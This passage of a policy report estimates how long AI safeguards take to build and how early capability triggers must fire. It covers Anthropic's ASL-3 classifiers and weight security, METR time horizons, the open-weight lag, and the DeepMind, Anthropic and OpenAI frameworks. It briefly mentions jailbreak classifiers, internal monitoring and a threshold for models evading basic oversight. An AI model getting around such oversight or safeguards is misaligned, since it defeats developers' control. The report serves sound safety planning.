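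Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He considers the protection against jailbreaks a partial success. He thinks Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them, and that the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without a similar policy.

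Besides inventing the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap enough to run on a large scale. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, and decided who should be exempt. Anthropic also had to make sure that other companies offering its models ran the same checks. People in different departments did this work, and many of them had other priorities. The executive responsible for the policy met with them regularly to coordinate it.

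Karnofsky does not say how many months each part took, but he attributes much of the difficulty to this coordination. This suggests that a company with a working classifier may still be far from a working safeguard. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, although he thinks some of the skills will carry over to other kinds of misuse. If so, the next safeguard of this type should take less time.

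Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security team faster and to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet but worries they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general.

Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security should achieve. Some thought it should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others were aiming for a lower standard that didn't cover theft by such employees, and he thinks the company probably meets it even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the 20 months were probably enough for the lower standard but not for the higher one.

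### How much of the 20 months was waiting?

The 20 months are the time between Anthropic defining ASL-3 and activating it, and neither date shows when engineers started or finished building the safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. If the safeguards had been ready six months earlier, Anthropic might have left them unused until then, and the interval would still have been 20 months.

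Little of the time spent on security seems to have been idle. Even with faster hiring, the company ended up with less protection than some of its staff had hoped for, which Karnofsky attributes to a lack of time.

The security work also had a head start. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team in 2022 was two people working part-time. By February 2024 it had grown to a few dozen, and the company planned to double it again soon. Some of that growth must have come before September 2023, or at least built on the first team's work. A company that begins with two part-time security staff should therefore plan for more than 20 months to reach the same point.

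The 20-month estimate may be too high for the classifiers. The researchers took up the problem because of the policy, so they probably did not begin serious work on the day Anthropic published it. A company that copied the design today could also skip some of the research, but it would still have to do the coordination itself and keep updating the classifiers after switching them on.

Twenty months is a reasonable, cautious planning estimate for building a package of safeguards like ASL-3 at a company that already has a competent security team. Switching on existing safeguards, as OpenAI apparently did when it restricted Astra in August 2026, takes far less time.

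The experience with ASL-3 is a poor guide to the next level. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, ASL-4 and ASL-5 would have required protecting model weights against state-backed attacks. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to finish in that time unless Anthropic paused development or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He led the 2026 revision that relaxed some of these requirements, so he had a reason to stress how hard they were, but his judgement is consistent with the estimates for chips and buildings.

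### Lead times compared

The estimates below measure different things. Some describe a single component and others a whole package, so they should not be added together.

| Safeguard | Estimated lead time | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent steps to protect weights | About a year, if the company makes them a priority | RAND | Medium: expert judgement about familiar kinds of work |
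| ASL-3, with classifiers and stronger weight security | 20 months from definition to activation | Anthropic's dates, Karnofsky's account | High for the dates, low for how much of the time was necessary |
| Secure processor and enclosure for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Low to medium: estimate for a related purpose |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including replacement of old chips | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Low to medium: wide range, and one company might need less |
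| Secure facilities and hardware supply chains | Years, with no exact figure | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Medium that it takes years, low for any particular number |
| Vetting of staff for SL5 | No figure; US government procedures are too slow for AI companies | Thiergart | Low |
| Protection of weights against state-backed attacks at Anthropic | More than 2 years without a pause or similar slowdown | Karnofsky | Medium: inside knowledge, but a stake in the question |
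| Option to use SL5 | Roughly 3 to 4 years from March 2025 | Thiergart and colleagues | Low: a goal, not a forecast |
| Some of the research for SL5 | Up to 5 years from 2023 | Ladish, citing RAND's interim report | Low: second-hand and old |
| Reliable detection of harmful training data | Unknown | Thiergart and colleagues | High that nobody can date it yet |

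## How early must a trigger fire?

A trigger has to fire earlier than the lead time alone suggests, because a developer also loses time before any building starts. If a model gains a capability the day after one round of tests, nobody will notice until the next round. Managers then have to read the results, argue about them and find the staff. The total delay T therefore has three parts:

**T = E + D + L**

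E is the evaluation interval, D is the time it takes to decide, and L is the safeguard's lead time, all in months. With tests every three months, one month to decide and a year to build, their sum, T, is 16 months. In the earlier example, the model crosses its risk threshold on 1 March 2027 and the lead time is twelve months, so work has to start by 1 March 2026. If testing and deciding take another four months, the trigger has to be set low enough that the developer's best model reaches it by 1 November 2025.

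Counting the whole evaluation interval is cautious, because a capability will on average appear about halfway between two rounds. But a developer that plans for the average will often be late.

### From months to capability levels

Tests measure capability, not the time left, so the developer has to convert one into the other. Suppose the measured capability of its best model doubles every d months. When the threshold is T months away, the model still has T/d doublings to go, which gives the rule:

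**trigger level = risk threshold × 2<sup>−T/d</sup>**

If capability doubles every four months and the total delay is 16 months, capability will double four times during the delay. The trigger must therefore fire at one sixteenth of the threshold, or about 6 percent. The gap between the trigger level and the threshold, called the safety buffer, is four doublings. The table uses the same doubling time and assumes three months between tests and one month to decide.

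| Lead time | Total delay | Doublings still to go | Trigger level, as a share of the risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 2.5 | 18% |
| 12 months | 16 months | 4 | 6% |
| 36 months | 40 months | 10 | 0.1% |

A lead time six times as long lowers the trigger level by a factor of about 180. Slower progress allows a much higher trigger level. If capability doubles every seven months instead of every four, the trigger for a twelve-month safeguard can be set at about 20 percent of the threshold.

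Testing more often helps only modestly. With monthly instead of quarterly tests, the trigger for the twelve-month safeguard rises from 6 to 9 percent. For the 36-month safeguard it rises from 0.10 to 0.14 percent, which hardly matters. A developer with a slow safeguard gains much more by building it faster.

### METR's measure of task length

The rule requires a capability that somebody measures regularly, on a scale where doubling is meaningful. The best-known candidate is the 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

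METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes people, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. For GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works alone, since AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

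Horizons had a doubling time of slightly more than six months from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A more recent fit to METR's data, in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), gives 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This finding concerns general capability at one company, so it does not directly give a doubling time for task length. But if task length was doubling every 5.5 months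 in the earlier period and its growth has sped up by the same factor, the doubling time is now about 2.75 months.

| Lead time | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 2.75 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 8% |
| 12 months | 13% | 1.8% |
| 36 months | 0.6% | 0.004% |

These percentages are easier to judge in hours. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours. This threshold is only an illustration and doesn't come from any developer's policy. At a doubling time of 5.5 months, the trigger for a twelve-month safeguard should be set at 22 hours. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours, so it could not say with confidence whether a model had reached the 22-hour trigger.

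A safeguard that takes 36 months needs a trigger at a time horizon of 65 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was already twice that in August 2025, so the developer should have started before GPT-5 came out. If the doubling time is 2.75 months, even the twelve-month safeguard needs a trigger at about three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon when Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, was already past that, at about five hours.

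### Why task length only stands in for risk

METR's tasks are self-contained problems that a computer can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A long time horizon on them is therefore fairly direct evidence that a model can automate AI research and some kinds of hacking, but only indirect evidence that it can help someone grow a pathogen. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons themselves were very different. A developer could perhaps use METR's doubling time to estimate how fast models are approaching a biological threshold, but it would need biological tests to find out how close its own model is to that threshold.

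Even within software, the length of the horizon depends heavily on the setting. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or more than two years of progress at 5.5 months per doubling. The paper also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If danger depends on messy real work, triggers based on METR's tasks will fire too early. But the benchmark may be a better guide to the danger from an attacker who needs help only with a few well-defined steps.

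Equal ratios of task length may also not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. At a doubling time of four months, a 36-month safeguard with a threshold of one working month needs a very early trigger, at about ten minutes. This is in the middle of the range where a small improvement produces a large jump in the measured horizon, so the developer cannot infer from such a jump how soon AI will be able to do the harder tasks.

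Most benchmarks have no natural unit like hours. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can rank models but cannot measure how many times better one model is than another. On such a benchmark, "6 percent of the threshold" has no clear meaning. With enough past models to compare, a developer can still find what scores models had 16 months before reaching a given level, and set the trigger there.

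### A margin for error

The rule so far gives a trigger that is early enough if everything goes as expected. If growth is a little faster or construction a little slower, the safeguard arrives late, which will happen about half the time.

Shops have the same problem with stock. A shop that sells ten bags of flour a day and waits six days for a delivery has to reorder when 60 bags are left. Since sales and delivery times vary, it reorders somewhat earlier and keeps the extra bags as safety stock. If it counts its stock only once a week, it also has to allow for a week's sales, just as a developer has to allow for progress between evaluations. The distance to the risk threshold corresponds to the remaining stock, and AI progress reduces it as sales reduce the stock.

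Let g be the number of doublings per month, which is 1/d. The buffer B, in doublings, is then:

**B = gT + z √(T s² + T² s<sub>g</sub>² + g² s<sub>T</sub>²)**

The first part, gT, is the expected growth during the delay. The square root combines three sources of error:

- Growth varies from month to month with a standard deviation of s doublings. Good and bad months partly cancel out, so the variance over the whole delay is T s².
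- The developer may have the average growth rate wrong, with a standard error of s<sub>g</sub>. This error does not cancel, because it pushes in the same direction every month, and its variance is T² s<sub>g</sub>².
- The total delay may be longer or shorter than planned, with a standard error of s<sub>T</sub> months. Capability grows by g doublings in each extra month, which gives g² s<sub>T</sub>².

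The developer chooses z based on how cautious it wants to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a z of 1.645 gives a 5 percent chance of being late.

The usual stock formula accounts for uneven sales and uneven deliveries but not for a mistaken average, because an established shop has years of sales records. An AI developer has only a few years of data, and the growth rate seems to have changed during that time.

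In the earlier example of the twelve-month safeguard, g = 0.25 and T = 16. If the monthly noise is 0.2 doublings, the error in the growth rate is 0.05 doublings a month, and the error in the delay is 4 months, the three variances are 0.64, 0.64 and 1.00. They sum to 2.28, and multiplying the square root, 1.51, by 1.645 gives about 2.5 doublings. Adding this to the buffer increases it from 4 doublings to 6.5, which lowers the trigger from 6 percent of the threshold to about 1 percent.

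The extra 2.5 doublings amount to ten months of progress, so in a typical case the safeguard will be ready ten months before anyone needs it. A developer that accepts a 20 percent chance of being late can set the trigger at 2.6 percent instead. The standard way to choose in inventory theory is to compare how bad it is to be late with how bad it is to be early. A 5 percent chance of being late is right if a month of lateness is about 19 times as bad as a month of earliness. For theft of dangerous weights the ratio may well be higher, but nobody has a good way to calculate it.

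### How large are the errors really?

The numbers in that example are illustrative, and the error used for the growth rate may be too small. Applying METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, to a starting doubling time of 5.5 months gives a doubling time between 1.8 and 4.2 months. The trigger for the twelve-month safeguard could then belong anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent of the threshold, before any margin for error.

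Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remain uncertain about it.

The formula also ignores uncertainty about today's capability. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, so the standard error is roughly 0.9 doublings. Adding the square of this error under the root widens the buffer from 6.5 to 6.9 doublings. The buffer is still somewhat too small, because the interval extends further above the estimate than below it, and underestimating the model's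 capability makes the trigger fire late.

The long-run doubling time looks more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if the doubling time is four months.

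The harm from such a shift depends on how the developer chose its threshold. If it set the threshold by testing a model on the same tasks, the threshold and later measurements contain the same error, so the ratio between them stays correct. If it instead reasoned that a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a human a working month, and compared that threshold with METR's measurements, the result is off by the full 1.2 doublings.

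### What the rule assumes

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of them fail to some degree:

- The developer knows where the risk threshold is. If the danger really begins at half that level, it loses one doubling, or four months in the main example.
- Capability grows exponentially at a steady average rate. When AI speeds up AI research, growth accelerates during the delay and the trigger comes too late.
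- The delays follow one another, and work on the safeguard starts from nothing. Preparing the decision before the test results arrive, or finishing part of the safeguard in advance, shortens T.
- The errors are independent of each other. In practice, a period of unexpectedly fast progress may also be one in which engineers are busy with new models, so construction slows at the worst time.

Capability also rises in steps as new models come out. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon went from about five hours to about twelve, a jump of 1.3 doublings. For a safeguard that already exists and only needs switching on, three months between tests and one month to decide add up to a four-month delay. If the horizon doubles every four months, the buffer between the trigger and the threshold is one doubling. A jump as large as the one from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 could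 go from below the trigger to above the threshold without any test in between. Both measurements are noisy, so the true jump may have been smaller. A developer can reduce this problem by testing partly trained versions before the model is finished.

Testing takes time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, because the software that runs the tasks breaks and people have to check suspicious successes by hand. A developer that wants monthly tests would spend a quarter to half of each month waiting for results.

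### Deadlines for different safeguards

A model's weights must be protected by the day it crosses the risk threshold, but some other safeguards are due later. This report has so far treated every safeguard as due on that day.

Weight security must be in place during training, because an unfinished model can already be dangerous enough to be worth stealing. Internal controls, such as monitoring what the model does on the company's own systems, are needed by the time employees start using it. Filters that stop customers from misusing a product are needed by release. Defences outside the company, such as repaired software and better screening of DNA orders, must be ready by the time somebody publishes weights with the same capability, because users can then remove any filter.

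If a safeguard is due r months after the model crosses the threshold, the developer can subtract r from the total delay T, and the trigger level becomes the threshold × 2<sup>−(T−r)/d</sup>, where d is the doubling time. The example below uses a total delay of 16 months and a doubling time of four months for every safeguard. The model crosses the threshold in training on 1 March 2028, and equally capable open weights appear six months after the model's release.

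| Safeguard | Due | Date in the example | Model must reach the trigger level by | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | When the model crosses the threshold in training | 1 March 2028 | 1 November 2026 | 6% |
| Internal controls | At first internal use | 1 April 2028 | 1 December 2026 | 7% |
| Product filters | At release | 1 July 2028 | 1 March 2027 | 13% |
| Society's defences | When open-weight models catch up | 1 January 2029 | 1 September 2027 | 35% |

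Real lead times widen the differences, because weight security has the earliest deadline and can also take the longest to build. Postponing the release extends the deadline for filters but not for weight security.

A company that uses one trigger for all its safeguards should therefore set it early enough to allow time for weight security. The filters will then be ready before they are needed, which costs some money, but a trigger timed for the filters would leave the weights exposed for months.

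### How long until open-weight models catch up?

The developer of a closed model can't control the last deadline in the table, because it depends on how far open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lag behind closed ones. Late-2026 estimates of this lag range from about two to seven months.

Lead times for general capability are at the short end. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first public closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of each open model's weights. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Raschka also gives 93 days for Kimi as of 3 December, but that figure includes the month after its release. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for someone preparing defences, because it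 is the time between the first public closed model at that level and the first open one.

The gap is wider for task length and for hacking. Mozilla puts it at 4.4 months on METR's tasks. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. On three of AISI's simulated networks, Kimi did about as well as a closed model from June, which came out roughly five months before Kimi's weights.

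AISI describes the gap as advance notice of when a capability will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. A bank that can secure its systems within three months of seeing a new closed model will probably be ready in time. But if the gap is five months, a national programme with a total delay of 16 months would have to start 11 months before the closed model is released, when the model may not exist yet and only its developer can judge how close it is.

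Defenders would gain some time if developers warned them when an unreleased model reaches a dangerous level. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores privately before any public model does. In the table's example, a warning in March 2028 would come four months before the release and ten months before the open-weight model.

Plans should not assume that the gap will stay constant, though. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. AISI's finding that the cyber gap held through the autumn is some evidence against the gap closing that quickly, but a cautious plan would use the lower end of the range.

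### The Thames Barrier: counting back from 2070

Flood planners already work backward from the date a new defence is needed. The Thames Barrier protects London from high tides, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, led by England's Environment Agency, requires an upgraded or new barrier to be operational by 2070. The agency has to choose a design by 2040 to leave 30 years for planning, approval and construction.

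The agency moved the decision date from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The sea had not risen faster than the plan expected, and the 2070 date did not change. The decision moved because the agency's estimate of the delay had grown.

Monitoring changed a different deadline, the one for raising the walls upstream of the barrier. Those walls need to be higher once the barrier would otherwise have to close more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) requires such works to be complete before water levels reach the thresholds, and uses projections to predict when that will happen. The barrier closed more often than expected, and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) moved the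 deadline from 2065 to 2050.

Some critics still think the plan is too slow. In *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke notes that the present barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953. Counting 31 years back from 2070 gives 2039, a year before the agency intends to decide.

The plan copes well with surprises because the sea rises slowly compared with the time it takes to build. When the deadline moved by 15 years, the agency still had 27 years to act. In AI, if the doubling time drops from 5.5 months to 2.75, the time left before any threshold is cut in half, and a developer that thought it had 24 months has 12. The agency also acts on a projected date rather than waiting until the water is measurably close to the limit, which would leave far less than 30 years.

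### When no measured trigger is early enough

A measured trigger cannot work if the best existing model is already above the trigger level, which is 1 percent of the threshold in the main example with the margin for error. The developer then has less time than it needs, and more testing will not change that. It should start work on the safeguard immediately, or slow model development until the safeguard is ready.

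The trigger also has to lie in a range where the tests are informative. METR's readings are unreliable above 16 hours, and Fithian's analysis suggests that they are a poor guide to difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. From 30 minutes to 16 hours is five doublings. A developer that wants to measure both the trigger and the threshold with these tasks therefore has a buffer of at most five doublings, which puts a limit on the lead time:

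| Doubling time | Margin for error | Longest lead time that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | None | About 23 months |
| 4 months | None | 16 months |
| 2.75 months | None | About 10 months |
| 4 months | As in the main example, 5% chance of being late | About 7 months |

Better tests with longer tasks would extend the range, but they are hard to make. METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measuring these capabilities is getting harder.

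On these figures, a measured trigger can work for a safeguard that takes half a year to build. It might work for something like ASL-3, which took Anthropic 20 months from definition to activation, but only if progress is slow and the developer accepts a large risk of being late. At any of these doubling times, it fails for safeguards that take three years, such as new chips or secure buildings. With the margin for error in the main example, the trigger for a three-year safeguard would be about 0.005 percent of the threshold, or half a minute if the threshold is a working month. Every current model is far above that level, so a test could only confirm that work on the safeguard should have started years ago.

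## Do the thresholds in company frameworks fire early enough?

The thresholds probably don't fire early enough for safeguards that take a year or more to build. The large developers leave a margin between the first warning and the danger, but where they explain it, the margin mainly covers the time until the next round of tests, which is the evaluation interval E in the formula T = E + D + L. None of their policies gives the lead time L, which is how long a safeguard takes to build.

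Google DeepMind's framework is the best case to follow because the company has published four versions of it and reported several occasions when a Gemini model set off a warning.

### Tests at every sixfold increase

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. One CCL is the ability to help an amateur carry out attacks that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The company planned "early warning evaluations", tests that a model should pass some way before it reaches a CCL.

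Google aimed to run these tests every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

Effective compute is a single number that estimates how well a model should perform, given its size, the amount of training data, the computing power used and the quality of the algorithms. It is based on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from the resources spent on training. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, a run that uses it has twice the effective compute. A developer that adopts that method and also triples its computing power increases its effective compute sixfold.

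Google estimated that a sixfold increase in training compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the usual practice of enlarging the model and its training data together. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so if both grow by the same factor, each becomes about 2.45 times as large (the square root of six).

Fine-tuning needs a separate trigger because it can make a model much more useful without adding much computing power. Neither this trigger nor the one based on effective compute measures danger directly. Effective compute predicts general performance, but a model's hacking ability can improve faster or slower than its overall performance.

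### What the buffer covers

A footnote in the 2024 framework defines the safety buffer. Google wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. The buffer is therefore as long as the interval between tests.

Suppose that a company's effective compute grows tenfold a year, so that a sixfold increase takes about nine months, and that a model reaches the CCL at 600 units of effective compute. The warning must then fire by 100 units. If the company tests a model at exactly 100 units, it has nine months left. If it tests at 99, the model may not trigger the warning, and the next test is due after another sixfold increase, at 594 units. The warning then fires less than two days before the model reaches the CCL.

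With this design, the warning never comes after the danger, but it can come at almost the same time. In the example, it comes a little under five months ahead on average. Anthropic took 20 months to go from defining ASL-3 to activating it. Effective compute grows about 46-fold in 20 months at this rate, so to leave enough time for a safeguard like that, the warning would have to fire at roughly 1/280 of the critical level instead of 1/6.

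If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or add other measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL without suitable security. Google was thus relying on its willingness to stop, and needed the buffer only to know when to do so.

### From fixed intervals to "alert thresholds"

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) replaced both fixed intervals with a plan to test Google's most powerful models "regularly". It also introduced the term "alert threshold" for a test result showing that a model may reach a CCL before the next tests. If progress made the safety buffer too small, Google could test more often or move the alert threshold.

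Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, tied the tests to releases. Google would assess a new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

Google requires a full assessment only for release, though it also tests unfinished versions where it considers this appropriate. This timing suits filters better than weight security, which must be in place during training. A model could cross a threshold in March and not get its full assessment until June, three months after the security should have been in place. Protection during those months would depend on an alert from an earlier model.

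The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, 2026) comes closest to explaining what the buffer is for. Its glossary defines alert thresholds as ones "which we set marginally earlier than our CCLs", in particular to allow for the possibility that a model reaches a CCL before the next cycle of assessments. The framework doesn't state how long any safeguard would take to build, and the specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached". Google's reason is that it cannot always anticipate what protection models beyond the current frontier will need. That is fair, but a company that waits until a safeguard is due before choosing it has no time left to build it.

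Other parts of Google's framework, however, suggest that an alert can start work on building safeguards. An alert leads to a response plan, which the glossary describes as preparation for future models that reach the CCL, and Google says it applies some mitigations before that point. But the distance between the alert and the CCL does not depend on how long this work takes, and the plan may also consist of raising the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

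As a company releases models more often, it also assesses them more often. If its buffer only has to last until the next assessment, it can then justify a smaller one, even though a secure data centre still takes just as long to build.

The decision time D is also hard to estimate from outside the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

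### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 added a second kind of threshold below the CCLs, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which marks a capability that could lead to significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches a TCL, Google assesses the remaining risk and applies mitigations in proportion to it. Google introduced TCLs to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner" (April 2026 update to Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

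A TCL is a risk threshold for a smaller harm than a CCL covers, so its safeguards are due when a model reaches it. The framework defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, to warn that a model is getting close to one. Google uses its early warning tests to judge how close a model is to a TCL, but it does not promise an alert before the model reaches that level.

A TCL could still provide lead time as a side effect. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) is almost identical to the CCL, except that the harm is "significant" instead of "severe". A company that has built filters and monitoring for the lower level has less left to do for the higher one. The time gained depends on how far apart the levels are, and the GovAI post points out that the framework never explains how significant and severe harm differ in practice.

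The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the circumstances it is running in. Google did not add a TCL for cyberattacks, where its alerts have fired most often.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the interval, so that training could continue while the tests ran. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the extra factor of 1.5 adds about two months. This is the only buffer in these policies that explicitly allows for anything beyond the interval, and the extra time was meant for running tests rather than building safeguards.

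In October 2024, Anthropic kept the factor of four but doubled the other interval to six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Its evaluators also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training, but the forecast again covered only the period before the next full round of tests. These rules remained in force until the company rewrote the policy in 2026.

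OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version instead ties tests to events, such as a new frontier model or an update with an unexpectedly large gain. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High can add to existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical can open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well.

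OpenAI sets different deadlines for different levels, which makes sense. But the Critical deadline is harder to meet, since the safeguards have to work while the model is still being developed. In principle, OpenAI could start building the Critical safeguards when a model reaches High. Whether that is early enough depends on how long models take to get from High to Critical, which the framework does not estimate.

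### Cheap indicators that start fuller testing

Dangerous-capability tests are expensive, and a developer whose models are well behind the best ones may have little reason to run them. METR has published a template for such developers that uses a cheap early indicator to determine when fuller testing has to begin. Microsoft similarly runs general benchmarks, for example of reasoning and software engineering, during and after a model's main training and before release. A strong result leads to a deeper assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities.

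Magic, a small company that develops coding models, set a single threshold in 2024. If a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Magic would introduce a full system of dangerous-capability tests. It promised to halt further development if those tests weren't ready by then.

Magic at least recognised that tests take time to build too. But relying on an easily measured indicator adds a stage before work on safeguards begins. The developer starts building tests when a model reaches the benchmark score, and starts on the safeguard only after the tests find the capability. A developer could skip that stage for the slowest safeguards by starting work on them as soon as a model reaches the score, but this would cause more false alarms. Fixed scores also become outdated quickly. The leading models passed 50 percent on LiveCodeBench long ago, so a developer that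 adopted Magic's trigger now would probably set it off with its first competitive model.

| Policy | What the developer measures | How often | What starts | Build time stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Closeness to a CCL | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | Response plan, with a hold if safeguards aren't ready | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Closeness to a CCL, with an alert threshold | "Regularly" | Response plan, which may include a hold | No |
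| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Closeness to a CCL or TCL | Before a new model's first external release, and after material gains | Response plan for an alert, mitigations for a CCL or TCL | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Capabilities of the next safety level | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | Next level's safeguards, or a pause | No |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Capability thresholds | Every 4x in effective compute or 6 months of fine-tuning gains | Stronger safeguards if Anthropic cannot rule out the threshold | No |
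| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical capability | With new frontier models and major gains | Safeguards before release (High) and during development (Critical) | No |
| Microsoft | General benchmarks | During and after main training, and before release | Deeper capability tests | No |
| Magic, 2024 | Score on a coding benchmark | At the end of a training run | Dangerous-capability tests | No |

### When the Gemini alerts fired

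Google's alerts have fired in two areas, with very different results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers their history up to November 2025.

The cyber alert fired for Gemini 2.5 Pro and then for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google looked more closely and concluded that neither model had reached the CCL, which at the time meant cutting the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared developers' tests, also recorded a model that set off this alert without reaching the CCL.

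Gemini 3 Pro also met the alert threshold. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's first set, which are pitched at the level of an experienced security professional, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results place the model's ability somewhere between the two sets, but they are little help in estimating how many months it was from the CCL.

The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. According to the model card that ConductAtlas excerpts, it too reached the alert threshold and stayed below the CCL.

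Each time, Google checked whether the model had reached the CCL, found that it had not, and continued to deploy mitigations. For Gemini 3 Pro, it judged that these mitigations substantially reduced the risk. The reports do not mention any safeguard that Google began building because of an alert.

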